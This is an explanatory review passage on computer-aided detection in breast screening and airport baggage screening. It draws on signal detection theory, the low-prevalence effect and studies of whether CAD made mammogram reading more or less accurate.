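# Computer-aided detection in mammography and security screening as evidence on how people search for rare targets

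## What is aided search for rare targets, and how is it measured?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a radiologist, who then decides whether the patient needs further tests. Manufacturers have sold it for mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, since 1998. Some airport baggage screeners use software that draws a box around a possible weapon or explosive, and some analysts of aerial and satellite images use programs that highlight possible vehicles or buildings. In each of these jobs, a person searches a long run of images for something that nearly all of them lack, an aid (the software) marks candidates, and the person makes the decision.

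The prevalence of cancer, meaning the share of inspected images that contain it, is typically 0.5% in European programmes that screen women every two years, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). A radiologist therefore reads about 200 examinations for each cancer. Guns in hand luggage are far rarer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2025), which runs the checkpoints at US airports, reported 6,678 firearms among more than 904 million people screened in 2024, or 7.4 per million. That figure excludes an unknown number of firearms that screeners missed.

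The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "computer-assisted detection" for software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image. In companion guidance on device submissions, it puts software that estimates the likelihood of disease, or names the disease, in a separate class. Products now often do both. One system in Sossavi and colleagues' review gives the radiologist both marks and a score from 0 to 100.

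### Where the aid sits in the work

In a second reading, the radiologist interprets the image alone, then views the aid's marks and looks again before making a final decision. In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, recommends different tests for the two. An aid for second reading can be tested in a single session, with the unaided decision recorded just before the marks appear. An aid for concurrent reading needs two sessions, at least four weeks apart, so that readers do not remember the cases. In second reading, a full unaided search gives the radiologist a chance to find targets that the aid fails to mark, but a radiologist who knows that marks are coming may not look as hard.

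An aid can also sort images before anyone reads them. The FDA's product class for triage software covers only programs that flag time-sensitive cases or move them up the queue, and that give the clinician nothing else from their analysis. Breast screening researchers use "triage" more loosely. In some of the schemes that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software clears low-risk mammograms with no human reading, so no radiologist can catch what it misses in them. These schemes removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the radiologists' lists. Other schemes also automatically recall the women with the highest scores. One scheme keeps at least one radiologist on every examination and adds a second only for those with the highest scores.

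In the remaining placement, the aid acts as an independent reader. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software can replace one of them. The other radiologist may never see the software's marks. If the two readings disagree, a further radiologist or a panel decides. A simpler rule skips that step and recalls the woman if either the software or the radiologist flags the mammogram.

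The same software can produce different results depending on how it is used in the reading process. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (2024) simulated one commercial system on 249,402 mammograms. The share of cancers caught was 1.58% lower than with two human readers when the system replaced the second reader, and 1.33% higher when it replaced both readers for cases it rated low-risk or high-risk.

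Papers use different labels for the same way of using an aid. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using one system in a screening service in Aberdeen. They use "triage" for an arrangement in which the software replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) calls the same arrangement a "supporting independent reader". It is safer to ask what the person saw, and when. In the live part of the Aberdeen study, the human readers saw the software's output only after they had made their decision, and only in cases where it favoured recall and they did not, so it could add recalls but not prevent them.

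### Four outcomes for the aid, two responses from the person

Each location in an image either contains a target or does not, and the aid either marks that location or leaves it unmarked. The person then decides whether to report a target there.

| What the aid does | The person calls a target | The person calls no target |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: it marks a real target | Target found | Target missed despite a correct mark |
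| Miss: it leaves a real target unmarked | Target found without help | Target missed; an omission error if the silence caused it |
| False alarm: it marks something harmless | Needless recall or bag search; a commission error if the mark caused it | False mark dismissed |
| Correct silence: no target, no mark | The person's own false alarm | Image rightly cleared |

The terms "omission error" and "commission error" come from research on cockpit automation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defines omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. People make commission errors when they follow an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence in front of them. Both are forms of automation bias, the habit of giving an aid's output more weight than it deserves.

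Omission errors are hard to count because a miss qualifies only if the person missed the target because the aid left it unmarked. People also miss targets without an aid, so researchers need to know how often they miss the same targets unaided. Skitka made that comparison with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that announced events on their gauges and map, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group still did better over the whole task, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so overall accuracy alone would have hidden the harm on the events the aid failed to announce.

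Skitka treats commission errors as possible only where there is an aid, which makes sense for a task in which the gauges were always right. But a harmless shadow on a mammogram can fool a radiologist even with no mark near it, so here too the fair measure is how many more false recalls occur when such a shadow is marked than when the same shadow is unmarked.

Scoring by image can also make both the reader and the computer look more accurate than they are. If the cancer is in the left breast and the reader recalls the woman for a harmless spot in the right, the recall counts as correct although nobody saw the cancer. Some studies therefore require the reader to mark where the cancer is.

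### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of images with a target that the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of images without a target that the reader calls negative. Positive predictive value is the chance that a positive call is right. It can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone because it also depends heavily on prevalence.

Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% examines mammograms from 100,000 women, 500 of whom have a cancer that shows on the image. The reader finds 400 cancers and misses 100. The reader also recalls a tenth of the 99,500 women without cancer, or 9,950. In total, 10,350 women come back for tests and 400 of them have cancer, a positive predictive value of about 3.9%.

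If half the images showed cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 89%. At 7.4 targets per million, the value would be about one in 17,000, and the false alarms would bring a checkpoint to a standstill. The rarer the target, the closer specificity must be to 100% for a positive call to have a good chance of being correct.

The same arithmetic applies to an aid. If the software had those rates, a marked mammogram would have a 1 in 26 chance of showing cancer, up from 1 in 200. An unmarked one would have a chance of about 1 in 900, since 100 cancers remain among 89,650 unmarked images. Someone who spends less time on unmarked images is therefore responding to real information, but those images still include 100 cancers. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to read a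 missing alert as proof of safety, whatever the software's miss rate. It argues that the danger grows as people trust the software more. That prediction comes from theory, and if people trust the software more because it detects more targets, there are also fewer unmarked targets left to miss.

### Criterion and discrimination

A reader's sensitivity can rise because the reader gets better at telling targets from non-targets, or because the reader becomes more willing to report a target. Signal detection theory, set out in detail in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), separates these two causes. Suppose each image produces some level of suspicion in the reader. Images with a target produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some cancers look harmless and some healthy tissue looks suspicious. The reader reports a target whenever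 suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, describe two equally trained doctors looking at the same scan. They have the same information, but they use different criteria because one is more afraid of missing a tumour and the other of causing needless surgery.

Discrimination is how well the reader tells targets from non-targets, wherever the criterion lies. (Psychologists often call it "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the medical term.) The usual measure is

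d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the medical sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Subtracting z of the false-alarm rate from z of the hit rate gives d', the distance between the average suspicion produced by images with and without targets. A d' of 0 means that the reader cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. Positive values mean that the reader is reluctant to report a target.

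Here are three readers of the same 100,000 mammograms:

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.56 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Cancers found | 400 | 450 | 450 |
| False recalls | 9,950 | 19,900 | 9,950 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Suppose reader A starts using an aid and then performs like reader B. A hospital that counted only cancers would credit the software with finding 50 more, but d' is unchanged. Reader A could have found the same 50 without software by recalling women on weaker evidence, with the same 199 extra false recalls for each extra cancer. If reader A instead performs like reader C, the 50 cancers come with no extra recalls, and the aid has improved the reader's ability to tell cancers from normal cases. B may still be preferable to A, depending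 on how many needless recalls are acceptable for each extra cancer found, which d' does not measure.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same thing graphically, by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. A and B are two points on one curve, and C lies on a higher one. The area under the curve ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and equals the chance that the reader would pick the right image from a pair in which only one has a target. It is about 0.93 for A and B and 0.97 for C. Aids have ROC curves too. The manufacturer of the Aberdeen system supplied four thresholds, from the most specific to the most sensitive, so a figure for the software's accuracy means little unless the threshold is also given.

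Both d' and the ROC area have limitations. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d' is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for targets and non-targets, and equal width is often doubtful. Researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no decisions, but they can with ratings on a scale, which also allow an estimate of the ROC area that does not require equal widths. The ROC area covers criteria that no working radiologist would adopt, so the FDA recommends also reporting sensitivity and specificity, taken from the reader's actual decision to recall or not.

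### Getting the numbers

All of these measures except the positive predictive value require a count of the targets that everyone missed. In a laboratory, this count is available because the experimenter knows which images contain targets. A common design has the same clinicians read the same old cases with and without the aid. The set contains a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does, so a few hundred images are enough. The FDA warns that this higher share will probably change how the readers perform. One reason to expect a change is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

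Field data avoid that problem but have others. A cancer that readers missed may be found later as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Counting these cancers takes years, and de Vries and colleagues could not yet calculate true sensitivity because they lacked a three-year follow-up. Screening studies often report cancers found per 1,000 women and the share of women recalled instead. Small numbers make even these measures imprecise. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that 10,000 screens yield about 50 cancers, with a margin of error of roughly 14 either way. An aid that raised detection by a tenth would add five cancers, which is within that margin. Airports can partly avoid these problems with threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect at work, so the agency knows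 exactly how many of those targets there were.

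## Why do people miss targets that rarely appear?

The low-prevalence effect occurs even when people have unlimited time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) with a rough imitation of baggage screening. Untrained volunteers looked for an object against a noisy background, then pressed one key for "present" or another for "absent". *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that these volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

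Older experiments had already shown that people watching for rare signals miss many of them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. A mammogram or an X-ray of a bag, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

Wolfe and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they had two people search together, forced people to answer more slowly, mixed common targets with the rare ones, and put several targets in one display. None of this helped people find more of the rare targets. A short burst of displays in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, did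 help when placed between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. It also produced more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from people being more willing to say "present".

### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

A screener searching a bag of 18 objects might examine one, decide whether it looks enough like a weapon, and if not, go on to the next. At some point the screener gives up and clears the bag. The rarity of weapons could affect both the decision about each object and the decision to stop searching.

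The rarity of weapons affects two of a screener's decisions. The first is whether each object is a weapon. When weapons are rare, a dark shape is more likely to be an umbrella handle than a gun barrel, so the screener demands more evidence before calling it a weapon. This required level of evidence is the criterion of signal detection theory, applied to each object separately. The second decision is when to stop searching. As one bag after another turns out to be harmless, the screener stops a little sooner each time, and eventually clears a bag without having looked at the weapon inside. Researchers call this stopping point the quitting threshold.

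Each change reduces both hits and false alarms, since a screener who examines fewer objects also has fewer chances to mistake one for a weapon. The two changes are therefore hard to tell apart using yes-or-no answers alone, but response times help. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Participants became very slow to say "absent" and raised more false alarms, but they did not say "present" any faster, as they should have if people simply become fast and careless with whichever answer they give most often.

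In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence smoothly over 1,000 bags, from 100% down to zero and back. The criterion and the time people took to say "absent" followed the changes, while d' and the time to find a target stayed the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence sets the criterion for each object and the quitting threshold separately. Behaviour lagged behind prevalence, and from the lag they estimated that people judge prevalence from roughly the last four dozen images.

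In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), fifteen novices searched simulated bags for guns and knives. At 50% prevalence they missed 6% of the weapons and took 1.5 seconds to clear a bag with no weapon. At 6% prevalence they missed 15% and took 1.2 seconds. As prevalence fell from 94% to 6%, their sensitivity (d') stayed at 3.6 while their criterion for reporting a weapon rose from −0.3 to 0.6.

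*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect, but the analysis found no reliable change in d'. The biggest shifts came from small studies, which often means that researchers left weaker results unpublished, so the true average may be lower. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

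The steady d' is a little puzzling if people also stop early. A weapon in an unexamined corner of the bag gives the screener no evidence, so early stopping should reduce discrimination too. The steady d' could mean that the stricter criterion causes most of the misses, but eye-tracking studies suggest otherwise. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) summarize these studies as showing that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them, and that when they do look, they are more likely to dismiss a rare target than a common one. Both mechanisms seem to contribute, in proportions that probably depend on the task.

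Some strictness is sensible. Take reader A from the earlier example, with a d' of 2.12, and suppose that this reader wanted only to make as few errors as possible, counting a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

where p is the prevalence. At 50% prevalence this is 0. At 0.5% it is 2.5, and the reader would find only about 40 of the 500 cancers, with about 20 false recalls. No screening programme wants that, because a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall. If it is about 200 times worse, the best criterion returns to roughly 0. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a problem only where people become stricter than the costs of the two errors justify.

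### Hasty key presses and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. Someone who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row may see the target just as they press it again. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Targets missed without the correction key | Targets missed with it |
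|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people with the extra key had missed 27% of the rarest targets, about as many as the people without it. Corrections lowered this to 10%, so they knew about well over half of their misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct themselves. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because only ten people had the key, each saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition, and they still missed the rarest targets more than twice as often as more common ones (10% versus 4%).

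Haste also can't explain everything that other researchers found. People can't correct a miss if they never looked at the target, and the people in Wolfe and Van Wert's 98% experiment did not speed up their most common answer. The pace of the work also matters. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag, according to figures Fleck and Mitroff cite, so slips are plausible there and a way to call the bag back would be useful. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses explain what radiologists miss.

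Dewis and colleagues offer a newer explanation, mind wandering. They had 60 people search online for a T among Ls, at either 10% or 50% prevalence. After a quarter of the displays, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People found fewer targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

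People who sense that they have just made a mistake, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often did, may be more willing to say their minds were wandering, so the miss could be causing the report. Mind wandering also made people slower to say "absent", whereas low prevalence makes them faster, so it can't explain why people stop searching early when targets are rare. It may well cause additional misses in a long, dull session.

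### Are trained people immune?

Radiologists have years of practice and strong reasons to be careful. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested them in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening workflow of an urban hospital, each under a fictitious name and record. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, still low enough to feel like ordinary screening. Fourteen radiologists read the cases, one radiologist per case, and none reported noticing anything odd. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours, at 50% prevalence.

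| | In the clinic, about 1% prevalence | In the laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases recalled | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore visible, at least to someone who expected to see many of them.

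The 30% should not be read as the hospital's usual miss rate, as one of the study's authors warned in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, because the set included cancers that radiologists had already overlooked once, a year or two before diagnosis. The comparison between the clinic and the laboratory is what matters, but the two differed in more than prevalence. Readers in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that a needless recall would not send a woman for a biopsy, which might have made them readier to recall. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. This addresses differences in effort better than differences in the consequences of a recall. They also explain why nobody can run an experiment that varies only prevalence. Clinicians would notice at once if a tenth of their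 screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% would need thousands of normal cases.

The rates in the table imply that the criterion changed from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, the direction that laboratory research predicts. They also imply a higher d' in the laboratory, 1.8 against 1.4, but with one reading per case in the clinic, that difference could easily be chance. Gur and colleagues varied prevalence for radiologists entirely within a laboratory and found no change in the area under the ROC curve. When they reanalysed the data, however, they saw a shift in confidence ratings that fits a change of criterion. The mammograms in Evans and colleagues' study carried marks from older CAD software, so their figures, including the 30% of cancers missed, are not a purely unaided baseline.

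Airport screeners show the same pattern. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues gave new US screeners five sets of bags to search for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners found a larger share of threats in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Because the set with common threats always came fourth, practice could explain some of that lasting gain. Caruso and colleagues attribute it to a looser criterion for reporting threats, which persisted after the fourth set. Part of the case for threat image projection is also that it adds known targets to the stream of bags.

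Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, professionals and novices did not differ reliably in how far their criterion shifted, but the shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. Presumably, people learn how rare targets are from a long run of "correct, no target" messages. Radiologists and screeners seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the size of the effect at work. Still, the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more than twice as many of the cancers in the clinic, where they had no such messages, as in the laboratory.

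### Targets that almost never appear

Most laboratory studies of low prevalence use rates between 2% and 5%, because testing rarer targets takes an enormous number of images. Mitroff and Biggs avoided this problem in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) by using data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the figure was 92%.

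The players were not professionals, and they had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which might account for part of the gap. But professional searchers also get less practice with rare items. The effect depends on how rare each kind of item is, so a searcher who sees targets fairly often can still be poor at finding one particular kind. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer. It appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, about a tenth of the rate for cancer as a whole. Guns at US checkpoints are rarer still, appearing about 200 times less often than an item at the game's 0.15% cut-off.

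### What this predicts for aids

An aid sorts images, or places within an image, into those where a target is more likely than before and those where it is less likely. With the software in the earlier example, a marked mammogram is about 35 times as likely to show cancer as an unmarked one. If radiologists respond to those odds as people respond to prevalence, they will accept weaker evidence at a mark and look at it longer. They will then find more marked cancers, but also recall more women because of false marks. Where the software has marked nothing, they will demand more evidence and stop searching sooner, so they will miss more unmarked cancers.

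A detection aid can increase the total number of cancers found even if it causes radiologists to miss more of the cancers it doesn't mark. Suppose an aid marks 400 of 500 cancers, and a radiologist working without it would find 80% of each group. With the aid, the radiologist finds 90% of the marked cancers but only 60% of the unmarked ones. The total found rises from 400 to 420, while the number of unmarked cancers missed doubles from 20 to 40.

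How quickly people would adjust to marks is less certain. In a second experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, a symbol before each bag indicated the chance of a weapon. In one condition, the chance was 50% after one symbol and 6% after the other. People learned what the symbols meant and gave up sooner on empty bags after the 6% symbol, but they missed about the same share of weapons after either. Each person saw only about a dozen weapons after the 6% symbol, which may have been too few to reveal a moderate rise in the miss rate. Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that people's sense of prevalence comes mainly from several dozen past images, and that explicit information adjusts it without replacing it. If so, a radiologist would spend less time searching an unmarked image but would not necessarily become much stricter.

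Unlike those symbols, a mark points to a place in the image. It draws the eye there, and possibly away from everything else, so only experiments with aids can show what effect it has. A project funded by the US National Institutes of Health is testing whether low prevalence is part of the reason AI aids have helped clinicians less than theory predicts, according to its abstract on Grantome.

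## Did computer-aided detection make mammogram reading less accurate?

In most studies of older CAD, radiologists recalled more women when they used the software. It is much less certain whether they found more cancers or fewer. Researchers have compared readings with and without CAD on more than two million American mammograms, but they still disagreed about what the comparisons meant more than a decade after the first system went on sale.

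### Approval, payment and spread

R2 Technology, a Californian company, made the first computer-aided detection system for mammography, the ImageChecker M1000, which the FDA approved on 26 June 1998. It digitised an X-ray film, searched it for suspicious areas and marked them on a screen. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes it as a tool for second reading.

The case for approval rested mostly on test sets of old mammograms that included a higher share of cancers than routine screening does. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) cited R2's own research, which suggested that radiologists overlook as many as 15% of breast cancers and that the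 software detects up to 85% of those. At those rates, radiologists who acted on every correct mark would find nearly 13 more cancers in every 100. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called the $179,500 machine "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* puts the early adoption rate of computer-aided detection (CAD) below 5%. Then Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to cover CAD in 2001 and raised its payment in 2002. The share of Medicare screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.5% in January 2001 to 79.7% in December 2009, The ASCO Post reported. In a 2016 survey described by MedImaging, about 92% of digital mammography facilities used it. By then, American insurers were spending more than $400 million a year on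 CAD.

The first clinical results looked good. In 2001, Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 women at a community breast centre, where the radiologist read each mammogram first without CAD and then with its marks. The marks raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers found by 19.5%. Three years later, David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues published a larger study comparing the periods before and after CAD. They found only 1.7% more cancers, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2011), and no significant change in cancers or recalls. Elmore and Carney, in the editorial *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, took Gur's results as a sign of how hard it is to move from enriched test sets to real screening.

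### Forty-three facilities, seven of them with CAD

In 2007, Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study that turned this disappointment into a public controversy. They linked records of 429,345 screening mammograms, taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, to cancer registries. They counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist had called the mammogram negative and a diagnosis followed within a year.

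Only seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years. All seven used ImageChecker, for an average of 18 months. So the evidence on reading with CAD comes from 31,186 mammograms, 156 of them from women with cancer.

| | Seven facilities before CAD | The same seven with CAD | 36 facilities that never had CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
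| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.70 |

The fall in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were both far too large to be chance, but the rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance (P = 0.32). Taking the rise in sensitivity at face value, Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies for each extra cancer found.

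They also fitted ROC curves to the data from all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences among the women, the radiologists and the clinics. The area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, so they concluded that CAD was associated with less accurate reading. Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, found the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

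### How accuracy can fall while sensitivity rises

In the earlier example, reader B caught more cancers than reader A only by recalling more women, so the area under the ROC curve was the same for both. Accuracy measured by this area can fall even as sensitivity rises, if the extra recalls find fewer cancers than the same number of extra recalls would have found without the software.

The formula for d' allows a rough check on whether that happened. Calculated from the seven facilities' rates, d' was 2.15 and the criterion was 0.22 before CAD, compared with 2.13 and 0.07 with CAD. If the radiologists had simply become readier to recall patients without CAD, raising their false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 12.8% with d' unchanged, their sensitivity would have risen to 84.4%, compared with the 84.0% they reached with CAD.

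The before-and-after difference therefore looks like a shift to a looser criterion, with almost no change in discrimination (d'). But with only 156 cancers, the true sensitivity with CAD could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, which would put d' between about 1.9 and 2.4.

If d' barely changed, the gap between 0.871 and 0.919 must come largely from the adjusted comparison with the other 36 facilities. Those facilities had fewer false recalls and about the same sensitivity as the seven had with CAD. Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago who became the study's most persistent critic, told Diagnostic Imaging (2007) that pooling the two groups was its most controversial step. He also thought the ROC curve looked wrong.

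The two groups differed before any facility adopted the software. At the 36 facilities, the women were older and had denser breasts, and the radiologists had more years of experience. (The magazine's account reverses the difference in experience.) Fenton's team adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unmeasured ones. Comparing the seven facilities before and after they adopted the software is better, since their patients and radiologists stayed much the same. That comparison strongly supports a rise in recalls but leaves the loss of accuracy in doubt.

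### Larger comparisons

Fenton's group repeated the study on a larger scale in 2011, with more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, as MDedge reported. Of these facilities, 25 had adopted CAD and had used it for an average of 27.5 months. Their specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, according to Health Imaging's summary of the *JNCI* paper. The drop was statistically significant, but it amounts to about 5 more false recalls per 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 30 in the first study. The seven early adopters in the first study may have been an unusually bad sample.

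According to Levman's *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2013), sensitivity rose by 1.4 percentage points at the facilities that adopted CAD, but it was lower with CAD than at the facilities without it. Yee's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011) reported similar sensitivity for invasive cancers with and without the software. The 2011 study used data from the same consortium of registries as the first study, for some of the same years, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

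Both studies used film mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of 625,625 digital mammography examinations that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the examinations.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| All radiologists: specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
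| All radiologists: women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| All radiologists: cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 107 radiologists who read both ways: sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| 107 radiologists who read both ways: specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Among all radiologists, chance could explain all of these differences, and the extra recalls had disappeared. However, in an ROC analysis of the 135 radiologists who had read at least one cancer case, accuracy was higher without CAD, with a partial area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.84 with CAD.

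The result that drew the most attention came from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their odds of catching a given cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). They were slightly stricter about calling a mammogram positive when they used CAD, but by the d' formula that would account for only about one of the six percentage points of lost sensitivity.

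Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, so this is the best evidence that CAD made people miss cancers, but it is fragile. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 225 of those women had cancer, and the radiologists missed roughly two dozen. A few more misses without CAD would have erased the finding. The radiologists also used CAD at some sites and not at others, so their patients and working conditions may have differed too. Lehman's team urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

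Fenton was less cautious about policy, and argued in an editorial on Lehman's study that Medicare should stop paying for CAD, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported. His conclusion does not depend on the subgroup result, because a tool that costs $400 million a year and leaves detection unchanged is hard to defend even if it does no harm.

### A randomised trial in England

None of the American studies assigned women to CAD at random. The main trial that did was Gilbert and colleagues' *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), which enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. English screening already used two human readers, so the trial tested whether one reader with CAD could match two without it. One woman in 30 had her films read only by two readers, one in 30 only by a single reader with CAD, and the other 28 had theirs read both ways.

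One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers did, 198 of 227 compared with 199. If the 227 are all the cancers that at least one arrangement found, the two arrangements often found different ones. Both found 170, only the two readers found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found the other 28. Two readers recalled 3.4% of women and one reader with CAD recalled 3.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

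Radiologists read the same films under both arrangements, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the result. It shows that a radiologist with CAD can perform very well, but the trial had no arm with a single unaided reader, so it did not directly measure what the software added. The gain over a single reader is inferred from other research, in which two readers find more small cancers than one.

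The trial also differed from ordinary practice because, as Nishikawa noted, the software gave no output in a small fraction of cases and the readers knew this could happen. They therefore had a reason to search every film properly.

Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, made a similar comparison in the United States in 2008, using 231,221 screening mammograms. Yee reports in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that Gromet found CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. Levman puts the improvement over a single reader at 9%. Good comparisons of this kind are scarce. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies among 1,049 abstracts.

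### Could better reading leave the number of cancers unchanged?

Nishikawa's main objection to before-and-after studies is that they measure the wrong thing. He argued at a 2011 congress, which AuntMinnie covered, that a radiologist who misses a cancer one year will often find it the next, so better reading leads to earlier diagnoses but does not increase their number after the first year.

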